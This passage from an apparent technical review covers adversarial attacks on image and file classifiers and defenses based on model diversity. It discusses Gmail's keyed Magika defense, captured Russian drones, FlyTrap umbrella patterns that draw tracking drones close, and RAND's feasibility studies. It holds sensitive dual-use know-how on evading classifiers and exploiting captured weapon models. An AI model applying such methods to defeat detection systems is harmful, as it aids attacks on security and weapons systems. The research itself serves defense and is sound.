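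Ding and colleagues recommend training replacements in advance, because it is dangerous either to keep using a leaked model or to shut the system down while a new one trains. For a fleet, the spare versions would have to be stored off the drones, or an enemy who captured a drone would get them too. Each drone would need a secure way to receive its replacement, and any that missed the update would remain vulnerable.

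The defenses also depend on how much of the training data the enemy has. Abdelnabi and Fritz assume the enemy has none, as do Jiyi Zhang and colleagues. Shan and colleagues allow 10%, which was not enough to train useful substitutes for the skin-cancer and ImageNet models, even by querying the leaked versions. An enemy with all the data could train many substitutes, as the attacker did in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

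An enemy who also knew the training method could train a similar set of variants and craft one attack against all of them. DVERGE's ensembles were about half as accurate against an outsider who copied their training method as against one who used ordinary substitute models. The variants that Abdelnabi and Fritz trained need the same test. Until they pass it, a defender whose training data may be public or stolen has reason to look for differences between models that the enemy cannot reproduce by training, such as a secret transformation of the input.

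## Gmail's file classifier: evidence from a production system

Google added a secret input transformation to Gmail's file classifier to stop transfer attacks. This is the best-documented case of a company deploying a model variant for that purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes how they attacked the classifier, tried several defenses and chose this one.

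The classifier, Magika, identifies an attachment's file type. Gmail has separate malware scanners for different file types and uses Magika, along with simpler checks, to choose between them. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type, the file may go to a scanner that cannot detect the malware. According to Google's *Magika* project page, the model processes hundreds of billions of files a week for Gmail and other services.

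Google also publishes Magika for anyone to use, and Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports over one million downloads a month. When Nasr and colleagues began, the public model had exactly the same weights as the one in Gmail, so an attacker could download a copy of Gmail's model and test attacks on it.

The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types, and measured the perturbation budget in changed bytes. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. Changing 5 of them was enough to fool it on 90% of files. When the altered files also had to keep working, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool it on 90% of files in each of seven common formats. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF between their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect,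 and it also had to pass checks other than Magika. The delivery shows that fooling one model can defeat the whole system, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

### Defenses that more substitutes overcame

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a private model that would resist attacks crafted on the public one. They assumed that the attacker knows the training code and the type of defense, and can collect similar training data. To simulate this attacker, they gathered 20 million files from GitHub and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Abdelnabi and Fritz had tested their variants against a weaker attacker, who had no training data.

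Retraining Magika from a new random seed reduced the success rate of attacks with 10 changed bytes from 90% to 35%. The attacker could recover most of the lost success rate by training more substitute models from other seeds and crafting each attack against all of them.

When the defender also changed the network's architecture, attacks from a single public model became less successful. The attacker responded by training substitute models with different numbers of layers and filter sizes. This raised the success rate again but did not guarantee success against a defender with large computing resources.

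Next, the researchers hid which bytes the private model reads by moving its three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and changing their lengths, while keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. Attacks built on a single substitute that read the wrong bytes transferred poorly to the target. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who could also send test files to the system and see its outputs could narrow down the positions and need fewer substitutes.

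For adversarial training, the researchers trained the private model on files altered to fool the public one. This helped only against changes no larger than those used in training, and attacks that made larger changes succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when training allowed 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when it allowed 15. Even the smaller loss would mean 2 billion more mistakes for every 100 billion files if it applied equally to Google's real traffic.

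The last of these defenses, gradient unpairing, trains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. For a private model f and a public model f′, the training loss is

$$L(f'(x),y)+\lambda\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y),\,\nabla_x L(f'(x),y)\big)$$

The first term keeps the public model accurate, and the second penalizes it when its input gradient points the same way as the private model's. The weight λ balances the two. In the first-order theory, the cosine between these gradients governs transfer, so reducing it should make the public model a poor substitute for the private one.

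The method comes from *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, where Hong, Carlini and Kurakin applied it to the case where a company keeps a large model on a server and publishes a smaller version for phones. They measured the fraction of a white-box attack's damage to accuracy that remains when the attack is built on the published model instead. On CIFAR-10, unpairing a full-size copy reduced this fraction from 1.00 to 0.09, with accuracy still at 91%. When the penalty weight λ was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 72% and the fraction rose to 0.86, so a stronger penalty can make both worse. On ImageNet, with a model compressed to 8-bit numbers, the fraction fell only to 0.91, and accuracy fell from 76% to 73%.

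Those tests assumed that the attacker uses only the published model. Nasr and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the unpairing and uses the same training to make more substitute models. Unpairing reduced transfer from the public model alone, but the number of bytes needed for 90% success dropped sharply as the attacker added substitutes. Changing the public model also doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

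An attacker could get around most of these defenses by sampling from the same choices as the defender. The number of sensible architectures and reading positions is limited, and an attack that works across many of them will probably work on the deployed model. To stop this, the defender needs far more possible variants than an attacker can sample, and attacks must transfer poorly between them.

### One round of encryption

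Google's deployed defense scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. In each round, AES replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with bytes derived from the key. The private network trains on files scrambled this way and receives every later file scrambled the same way.

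An attacker can build the same system with a different key, but this substitute's gradients only show which bytes to change under the attacker's key. Google's key turns the same new bytes into different values, which may not fool the private network. Even the shortest standard AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the attacker cannot try them all as they could try reading positions.

The network can still learn because the encryption is consistent. Two files that begin with the same 16 bytes still share their first 16 bytes after encryption, and many file types have a characteristic opening. Nasr and colleagues also tried a mode that removes this consistency by making each encrypted block depend on the blocks before it, but it reduced accuracy too much.

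More rounds had a similar effect. Changing one byte of a block alters four bytes of the output after one full round of AES and all 16 after two, so nearly identical blocks give the network inputs that look unrelated. Standard AES uses at least ten rounds because it must hide a message from someone who can read the encrypted text. One round would be far too weak for that, but an attacker who emails a file to Gmail never sees the encrypted bytes.

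In the main test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key and random seed, and crafted every attack against all of them together. Attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Scrambling a file added less than a microsecond, while Google says Magika takes about 5 milliseconds to classify one. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break ADP and a dozen other published defenses, took part in the study.

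Stronger attacks could still be possible. The 512 substitutes were an eighth of the largest pool used against hidden reading positions. An attacker also has little reason to stop at 50 bytes, because in most common binary formats more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes can change without affecting what the file does, and nobody looks at them. Nasr and colleagues found that changing many bytes at random can also fool the protected model, so some of the 20% may be ordinary errors rather than transfer.

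They also acknowledge that attacks crafted on unrelated models might transfer, and that the defense does not stop an attacker who has the key and the weights or one who can send the system many test files. They claim only that the public model no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

### Earlier secret-key defenses

Researchers have combined secret keys with image classifiers since at least 2018, when *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* appeared, and the record of these defenses is a reason for caution. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), AprilPyone and Kiya divided each image into small blocks and used a key to shuffle the pixel values in each block, invert half of them or encrypt half of them. The version that used encryption had 92.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.5%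 under PGD with a budget of 8. The attacker in these tests had the network's weights but had to guess the key.

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues reduced the shuffling version's accuracy to 0% without finding the key. An attacker who has the weights and training data can train a stand-in for the secret transformation by looking for any transformation that lets the captured network classify the training images correctly. The stand-in has usable gradients even if it doesn't match the real transformation.

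Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defense, LINAC. It fits a small neural network to each image, starting from a secret random seed (the key), and passes that network's internal values to the classifier. The classifier was 93% accurate with the right key. Across 100,000 guessed keys, its accuracy averaged about 30% and peaked at 57%. The table shows how well LINAC resisted attacks with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not have the key.

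| What the attacker used to craft the attack | Accuracy of LINAC |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC networks with the attacker's own keys | 75.6% |
| Ten networks with a simplified, easier-to-attack LINAC | 51.2% |
| Two adversarially trained networks, used separately | 55.0% and 39.2% |
| All 23 of these networks | 37.0% |
| The trained stand-in | 35.3% |

Attacks crafted on copies of the defense with other keys were among the weakest, and attacks crafted on one adversarially trained network with no key did far better. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, a follow-up to the shuffling defense, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) acknowledge that well-designed attacks get past the earlier method. Their new version was also more vulnerable to attacks crafted without a key. It kept 70.7% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks crafted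 on a copy with a guessed key, but 64.7% against attacks crafted on the ordinary public network it was built from. In the main Gmail test, every substitute had a key, so the 20% success rate may not be the best that an attacker without the key could achieve. The Gmail defense still needs to be tested against attacks crafted on adversarially trained substitutes that read the bytes unscrambled.

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) describes earlier keyed models as robust against white-box attacks but not black-box ones, and proposes choosing at random among several such models. The 0% result for pixel shuffling shows that even the claim about white-box attacks depends on the attack used.

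### From files to images

Nasr and colleagues think their defense works partly because file types have very different patterns, which remain recognizable after some scrambling. They are unsure whether it would work on harder tasks, where the patterns are subtler and scrambling might reduce accuracy too much. Finding a camouflaged truck in an aerial photograph is probably such a task.

Camera images also lack the exact repetition that helps with files. Files of the same format often begin with identical bytes, while two photographs of the same truck differ slightly in almost every pixel because of lighting and sensor noise. The AES table turns brightness values of 120 and 121 into unrelated numbers, and the mixing step spreads the difference to neighboring values. A network that sees only the output would have trouble learning that the two photographs are nearly the same.

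Milder scrambling reduces accuracy less, and the loss grows with the size of the scrambled blocks. When AprilPyone and Kiya shuffled values within blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 94.5%, close to the 95.5% of an unprotected network. With blocks of 16 by 16, it was 76.2%. An older method, which shuffles across the whole image, reached 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 10.0% on ImageNet. Their own methods, with 4-by-4 blocks, reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than two percentage points, so a light transformation can preserve most of the accuracy. MaungMaung and colleagues lost about eight points, from 80.2% to 72.0%, but they retrained only the network's first and last layers, for a single pass through the data.

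### A key on a captured platform

Gmail's key stays on Google's servers, so an attacker would have to break in to get it. A drone that classifies images on board has to carry its key, or at least a chip that can apply it. If the whole fleet uses one key and one network, an enemy who captures a drone and extracts both can mount white-box attacks on every other drone. AprilPyone and Kiya suggested using their method in self-driving cars, but assumed that nobody could extract the key. Hong and colleagues think it fair to assume that attackers can get at any model on a device they own, because nothing limits what they can do with the device.

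Tamper-resistant hardware would help less than it seems. If it protects only the key, the enemy still has the weights, and an enemy who also has the training data could try the stand-in attack that defeated pixel shuffling. The enemy can also feed the captured drone unlimited images and observe its answers. If they can also read the data passing from the chip to the network, a few known inputs and outputs would reveal the key material, because one round of AES is weak.

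Giving each drone its own key and a network trained with it is more promising, because a captured drone then gives the enemy one more model with the wrong key for the others. In the Gmail test, the attacker already had 512 such models and still succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes. Compound attacks using seven leaked versions succeeded 75% of the time against Ding and colleagues' image classifiers. The tasks and budgets are too different to compare the rates directly, and a captured model would be a somewhat better source for attacks than a substitute because it shares the defender's training data. But the Gmail result is the best evidence so far that a fleet of variants could withstand many captures, if the method can be made to work on images.

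The closest test on images is *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which gave each device's network a different key without scrambling the input. The key sets how strongly the network weighs its internal signals and which internal values it should never produce on ordinary images. The device raises an alarm if one of those values appears. On CIFAR-10, strong attacks usually transferred to a network with another key but set off its alarm more than 90% of the time. A weaker, single-step attack with a budget of about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale reduced the second network's accuracy from 93.6% to 44.7%, and the alarm caught fewer than 1% of the altered images.

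Keys may also help a defender identify which device an enemy has captured. Shumailov and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell which of four keyed networks an attack came from. It was right 72% of the time for single-step attacks and 40% for a mixture of attack types, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even a rough indication could help a drone operator who knows only that several aircraft are missing decide which variant to replace first.

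Changing a key requires retraining its network, so giving every device its own key would require training a network for each one. Shumailov and colleagues considered this impractical for devices that sell for a few dollars and suggested dividing them into perhaps several dozen families, each with its own key. With 40 families of equal size, capturing one device would expose 2.5% of the fleet to a white-box attack.

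## Military field conditions: capture, physical attacks and their limits

To exploit a captured drone, an enemy has to read its model and design a pattern that fools it outdoors. The war in Ukraine provides public evidence that armies recover AI-equipped drones and can read some of what is on them. Evidence on whether such patterns work outdoors comes mostly from experiments.

### What captured drones have revealed

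The most detailed public case concerns the Molniya, a Russian attack drone. On July 6, 2026, one exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of this and other drones that struck the city. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

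The module was unencrypted, so the experts could read its contents. They found terrain images that could keep the drone on course and code showing what kinds of target it would recognize and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the reported target was propane tanks and that Nvidia identified the module from photographs. Both accounts rely on the same newspaper investigation, and neither mentions the model's weights. The experts could probably have copied the weights too, because a drone without a radio link has to carry its model on board.

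Public reports of other finds mostly describe hardware. In June 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quoted Ukraine's military intelligence agency on the V2U, a drone that searches for and selects its own targets. The drone used a Jetson Orin module on a Chinese Leetop A203 computer, though *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) calls the board an A603. In August 2026, the agency reported a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, but *War&Sanctions* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) concludes only that the missile may use AI.

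In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026) counted seven types of Russian weapon listed with Nvidia components in Ukraine's public database of recovered parts by November 2026. A listed component doesn't show that anyone recovered a working model. But shared hardware probably helps the captor, because a method for reading data from one Nvidia Jetson module may work on another, even if the two run different models.

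The boldest claim about a captured model is a Russian one about the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone-engineering center, described it in October 2026 as a fairly simple machine. He says in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) that the Hornet flies a set distance to a road, turns along it and looks for the types of object in its database. Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026) adds the claim that the drone confuses trucks with buses.

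In December, Kuzyakin announced that his engineers had opened the Hornet's "brain". Миронов (2026) reports in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* that they ran it in simulated flight, where it carried out missions and destroyed targets, until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin also said they gained access to the Ukrainian army's protocols and data libraries.

If this is true, the engineers have a working copy of the system and can test as many inputs on it as they like. But the claim comes from one engineer on the opposing side, through state media and without technical evidence. The report doesn't mention any pattern designed to fool the Hornet. No attack built on a captured military model appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none exists, since an army with such an attack would want to keep it secret.

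Russian forces have tried to fool drones with paint. Croatian journalist Silvija Novak described trucks with zebra stripes in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (June 2026), noting that many people doubted the stripes would work because human operators still took part in key decisions. Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, compares the stripes to the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. He reports that the stripes could hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly.

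The stripes appeared six months before Kuzyakin's announcement, and no public evidence connects them to a captured model. They may work by making a truck look unlike the trucks in the training photographs. If so, they could affect every model trained without pictures of striped trucks, even if the models differed in other ways, and adding such pictures to the training data would help more than changing the network design.

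### FlyTrap: one umbrella, three commercial drones

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a printed object could fool drones whose software the object's designers had never seen. The targets were small camera drones that follow a person selected by the user. A tracking network draws a box around the person in each new frame, and the drone flies forward or backward to keep the box at its original size.

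The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the network draw a smaller box around part of the umbrella. The drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. If the box is half as wide as it should be, the drone must halve its distance to restore the box's original size, for example from 12 meters to 6. It may then be close enough for the attacker to catch it with a net gun or hit it with the umbrella.

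Xie and colleagues designed patterns for four tracking networks: MixFormer, a transformer, and three versions of a convolutional tracker called SiamRPN. They also made "progressive" patterns, with finer details that become visible as the drone approaches and shrink the box further. In outdoor tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the network, an experimenter carried the drone by hand, following the tracker's output. The progressive patterns brought the drone within half a meter from all seven starting distances on both networks tested, while the simple patterns never brought it that close.

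However, the progressive patterns transferred badly. Xie and colleagues tested each pattern on the other networks using recorded video. Their score averages the share of successful frames over a range of lenient and strict criteria, so it is not a transfer rate in the usual sense. Progressive patterns scored 53.6% on the networks they were made for and 4.0% on the others, keeping about 7% of their original score. Simple patterns scored 33.9% and 13.1%, keeping about 39%.

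The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what tracking software the drones used. The table gives the share of flights in which the drone came within each distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m (net gun) | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
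| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

The attack transferred between products and between two manufacturers, although the attackers had not captured either company's model. But of the printed umbrellas, only the one with the simple pattern for MixFormer worked. The success rates are also uncertain because there were so few flights. Six successes in ten could plausibly come from a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

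The successful pattern looks like a standing person, which Xie and colleagues think may explain why it transferred. The trackers may have locked onto a small picture of a human. In the video tests, a cropped photograph of the person being followed scored 36.0%, slightly more than the average simple pattern. The photograph was much less effective when both the person and the place changed. Flights with an ordinary printed photograph would help show how much of the success came from resemblance and how much from a weakness specific to neural networks. If most of it came from resemblance, adding more trackers that recognize people will not help.

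The study also tested a published defense that compares the tracker's output with that of an object detector and a network that estimates human posture, and raises an alarm if they disagree. The defense detected 88.8% of ordinary FlyTrap attacks. When Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to fool all three networks, the alarm rate fell to 52.4%, lower than the 66.3% for a plain umbrella. An enemy who captures a drone with this defense would have everything needed for such an attack.

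### RAND's case that the danger is smaller

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military uses of AI than academic work implies. Their reasons are that an attacker needs a great deal of knowledge and has to make a pattern work from angles and distances that the defender chooses, and that other forms of concealment are often cheaper and more effective. Their scenario is a search that uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to find one valuable target, with people reviewing whatever the AI finds.

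Researchers tested printed patches on a Jeep in the desert. A drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 meters), and three detection models, each trained on a different dataset of vehicles or overhead images, analyzed the video. The researchers designed the patches with complete knowledge of the models, so the test was white-box and did not measure a transfer rate. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero.

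The patterns were much less effective outdoors. They disrupted the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 meters), where the camera could no longer distinguish them. Even at 100 feet, the example images show the models marking the Jeep as two objects instead of one, which is an error but doesn't hide the Jeep. Woo and Lee's roof sheet worked better outdoors, so the Jeep test does not set an upper limit on outdoor performance.

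The limit of 100 feet also depends on the camera. A patch covers half as many pixels from side to side each time the distance doubles, so with the same camera, a patch that just works at 100 feet would have to be four times as wide at 400 feet. A sharper camera would help the attacker in this respect, because a small patch would work from farther away. At the distances from which large surveillance aircraft operate, Li Ang Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as big as a football field, which is too big to put on a moving vehicle.

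They also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would fail about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to follow the vehicle. This fits one failure in every 100 frames at 30 frames per second. But consecutive frames look nearly the same, so failures would probably come in bunches. A patch could then hide a vehicle for a minute or more and fail repeatedly when the drone reached a new angle. The average failure rate would be the same, but the track would have long gaps.

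RAND's results apply best to surveillance from a distance. An attack drone has to fly up to its target, which brings it close enough for its camera to capture a patch clearly. Meduza reports that the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war so far has been in this final stage, to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. FlyTrap disrupts a similar task, but it worked well at up to about 20 meters, and a drone diving at 30 meters per second covers that distance in less than a second. Disrupting its tracking that late may not save the target.

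### Does capture supply the missing knowledge?

Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) say in *Ares* that only insiders with access to the algorithm and training data can mount white-box attacks, and that organizations mainly worry about outsiders. This is reasonable for a model on a guarded server, but a weapon that lands in enemy territory gives an outsider the same access to the model, though usually not to its training data. Commercial drones don't have to be captured, because an attacker can buy one and reverse-engineer its tracking network, as Xie and colleagues point out.

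RAND's own experiments suggest that knowledge matters less than either side of this argument assumes. Li Ang Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network to 73% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then attacked it with the single-step gradient method.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
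| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Capturing the weights improved the attack by 10 percentage points at most, because it was already highly effective without them. This weakens RAND's claim that knowledge is a major barrier. It also weakens the case for model diversity, which at best leaves the captor knowing as little about the remaining models as an attacker who has captured nothing. The researchers caution that results will vary between models, and larger networks have shown much bigger differences between white-box and transfer attacks.

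In the Jeep test, by contrast, the attacker had complete knowledge and still could not hide the vehicle, so a captured model would not have been enough by itself. But a captor can also use a working detector for trial and error. Engineers can paint a truck, film it from the air, run the video through the captured detector, and change the paint until the detector misses the truck, all without understanding the network. If the Russian account of running the Hornet in simulated flight is accurate, Kuzyakin's team already has most of the equipment for such tests. RAND's results may therefore underestimate what an enemy could do with months to experiment, though the patterns would still have to be large enough for the camera to see.

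Random switching between models would do little to slow this work. Ahmed and colleagues built a simulated wargame in which a defender answered each query with a model drawn from a pool of up to six CIFAR-10 classifiers. At each turn, the attacker received the gradient of the defender's model and changed the image by one small step. In general, the attacker always won, and adversarial training delayed this only slightly. Such a delay might help an online service that can detect repeated queries, but it hardly matters to a captor who holds the whole pool and can run the attack in a workshop.

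Capture can also reveal what different models have in common. The code in the Molniya showed what kinds of target it would attack, and every variant built for the same mission would need much the same list. A defender who knows that a drone targets propane tanks can cover them or put empty ones elsewhere as decoys, neither of which requires calculating gradients.

### Decoys and camouflage that fool every model

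RAND's point about cheaper deception is harder to answer. An inflatable truck has the outline, size and color of a truck. A detector that calls it a truck is responding to the right features, which Ilyas and colleagues call robust. Separately trained models share those features because the features make the models useful. Detectors that ignored them would also miss real trucks.

Neither picking a model at random nor taking a vote among models helps when every model makes the same mistake. Suppose a road has 10 real trucks and 30 decoys that fool every model. A drone that strikes one of them at random has a 25% chance of hitting a real truck, whether the fleet carries one model or fifty.

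A net or tarpaulin over a truck similarly removes the information that any camera-based model needs to detect it, and a person viewing the same image will often miss the truck too. Antipov (2026), in *Невидим для человека и для ИИ*, reports on a more advanced example, an octopus-inspired camouflage from China that is said to deceive both the eye and neural networks. If it works as described, adding more networks that use the same kind of image would be a poor defense.

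Using different types of sensor is a more promising defense than using different models. A plastic decoy may look real on camera but give the wrong heat or radar signature, and a truck under a net may still have a warm engine. RAND recommends combining several types of sensor for similar reasons. The enemy can respond with heated or radar-reflecting decoys, but these take more effort to build.

Adversarial patterns still have some advantages over decoys. Paint moves with the vehicle and doesn't need a crew to set it up. A garish pattern puts the vehicle at greater risk when people watch the drone's video, because it attracts their attention, but that risk disappears if the drone has no operator. Experts believe that the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia caused without a human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). As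 armies remove people from targeting decisions, patterns that fool only machines become more useful, as do sets of models that aren't all fooled by the same pattern.

### Military programs and advice on varied models

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which developed defenses meant to resist many kinds of attack and tools for testing those defenses. Its SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. Such a team could check whether one pattern defeats several fielded models, but neither program's aim requires armed forces to field different models. The federal moving-target research that NITRD promoted in 2010 concerned computer networks.

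RAND's advice is more direct, although it is not doctrine. It recommends that the Defense Department maintain several distinct models, each recognizing targets at a different image scale, and combine their outputs. A patch usually works only within a certain range of sizes in the image, so it is unlikely to fool all the models. Varying the scale is a more specific kind of diversity than varying the starting weights. RAND did not test the combination against a patch designed for every scale at once.

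In the same study, Li Ang Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was quickest to notice a failure, withdraw the equipment and replace it. For AI, they expect a countermeasure to take days or weeks to develop and a software update to take hours to deploy. The time needed to notice an attack is unpredictable and depends partly on luck.

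One simulation shows how well an update can work once the defender knows about a trick. Adding the bright radar echo of a one-foot metal reflector to images of military vehicles lowered a detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and identifying vehicles, from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The enemy did not adapt in this test, for instance by using larger reflectors.

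RAND considers keeping "shelved models" in case a deployed model is stolen. The defender splits the training data into equal parts, trains one model on each and deploys only one of them. If an enemy steals it, the defender switches to the next. In a test on CIFAR-10, three models that were each trained on a third of the data kept only 10% to 12% accuracy against an attacker who knew nothing about them. A single model trained on all the data kept 18% against such an attacker, and 8% when the attacker had its weights. Switching to a shelved model would therefore leave the defender only 2 to 4 percentage points better off than continuing to use a stolen model trained on all the data. Andreina and colleagues found large gains from splitting the data, but they used their models together as an ensemble rather than one at a time. RAND recommends shelved models only where theft is very likely or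 the defender has enough data to train every model well.

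## The cost of building, testing and maintaining many variants

Models kept in reserve, like variants in service, protect a fleet only if the defender has already paid to train and test them. An ensemble also needs more computing power on every drone. For a weapon, testing is probably the largest of these costs, because much of it requires flights, test ranges and people, while computers do most of the training.

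### Training and storage

Collecting the data can cost more than training the model. Ding and colleagues give the example of rare skin lesions, where it may take years to gather the images, have specialists review them and remove information that identifies patients. Collecting new data for each variant would repeat that work, so most methods reuse one dataset. Dividing one dataset among the variants also avoids new collection, but Andreina and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

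With a single dataset, the main cost is computing. Jiyi Zhang and colleagues point out that the cost of training copies independently grows in proportion to their number, while the cost of training them together to resist each other's attacks grows with the square of that number. Joint training compares the variants in pairs, and m variants form

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 28 for eight variants and 1,225 for 50. Going from 8 to 50 would multiply the cost of independent training by about 6 and the number of pairs by 44. Abdelnabi and Fritz limit the cost of each training step by comparing only three random variants at a time. A step then covers 3 of the 28 pairs when there are eight variants, but it would cover only 3 of 1,225 when there are 50.

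Joint training also requires the defender to choose the number of models in advance. Ding and colleagues consider this poorly suited to replacing captured models, because nobody knows how many models the enemy will capture or when. Their own method trains each version separately, but it requires training more models than it uses. They trained 50 candidates to obtain a sequence of eight, or about six training runs per version used.

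Hardening a single model with adversarial training that uses ten attack steps per image takes roughly as much computing as training eleven ordinary models, because it needs about eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one. Computing time alone is therefore a weak argument against building variants.

Rewriting a finished model avoids retraining. A secret seed determines the changes, so the developer can store one model and a short seed for each copy. This saves little storage on the ground, since 1,000 models of 80 megabytes each fit on an ordinary disk. The smaller size could matter more when sending a replacement to a drone. An 80-megabyte model takes about 11 minutes to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, while a seed takes a fraction of a second. But a rewritten copy would still share the captured model's underlying weaknesses.

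### Running several models on a small drone

The table compares what a drone has to store and run under each form of diversity, where k is the number of models in the pool. Neo's filter, which catches attacks crafted using retired models, needs all the captured versions as well as the current one.

| What the drone uses | Models in memory | Models run on each image |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model, shared or its own variant | 1 | 1 |
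| Randomized selection | k | 1 |
| Full ensemble | k | k |
| Ensemble that stops when enough members agree | k | A few, up to k |
| Neo's filter after j captures | j + 1 | j + 1 |

Song and colleagues measured how long ensembles took to run on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer with a graphics processor. Running the models simultaneously saved little time, and the time for a full ensemble grew in proportion to the number of models. Running the models one after another, and stopping when enough had agreed, cut the time by a factor of up to 5 with similar accuracy and protection.

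If each model takes 10 milliseconds, an ensemble of 20 takes 200 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 30 meters per second covers 6 meters. If early stopping makes the ensemble five times as fast, the drone covers 1.2 meters. However, early stopping saves the least time when the models disagree, which an attack is likely to cause. A designer with a fixed deadline has to allow for the full 200 milliseconds or accept a less certain answer.

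Memory is less of a problem for small models. Twenty models with 10 million weights each, stored in two bytes per weight, take up 400 megabytes, and a Jetson module has several gigabytes. Far fewer large detectors would fit.

Energy use depends on how long the processor is busy. Suppose the drone analyzes ten images per second and the processor draws an extra 10 watts while it works. One model that takes 10 milliseconds per image adds an average of 1 watt. Ten such models keep the processor fully busy and add 10 watts, so twenty could not keep up with the camera. If flying takes 100 watts, going from one model to ten raises the total from 101 to 110 watts and shortens the flight by about 8%.

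Per-platform variants avoid this overhead because each drone runs only one model. Training new models on board would use more energy, but a drone could do it while charging. Song and colleagues found that training was up to four times faster when it started from an altered copy of the factory model instead of from scratch.

### US rules on changed models

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main US policy for weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. It does not apply to unarmed drones. The department distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further help.

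Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships from attack. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to put it outside the earlier approval. If each of eight variants needed separate approval at both stages, the developer would need 16 approvals instead of 2.

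Developers can probably avoid separate approvals when the variants come from one training method and have the same targets. A developer could describe the whole set in the first application so that one approval covers them all. A later variant with a new design or a secret transformation of its input would be harder to include under an existing approval. The Department of Defense sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference, but a working group can advise on whether a system needs the review.

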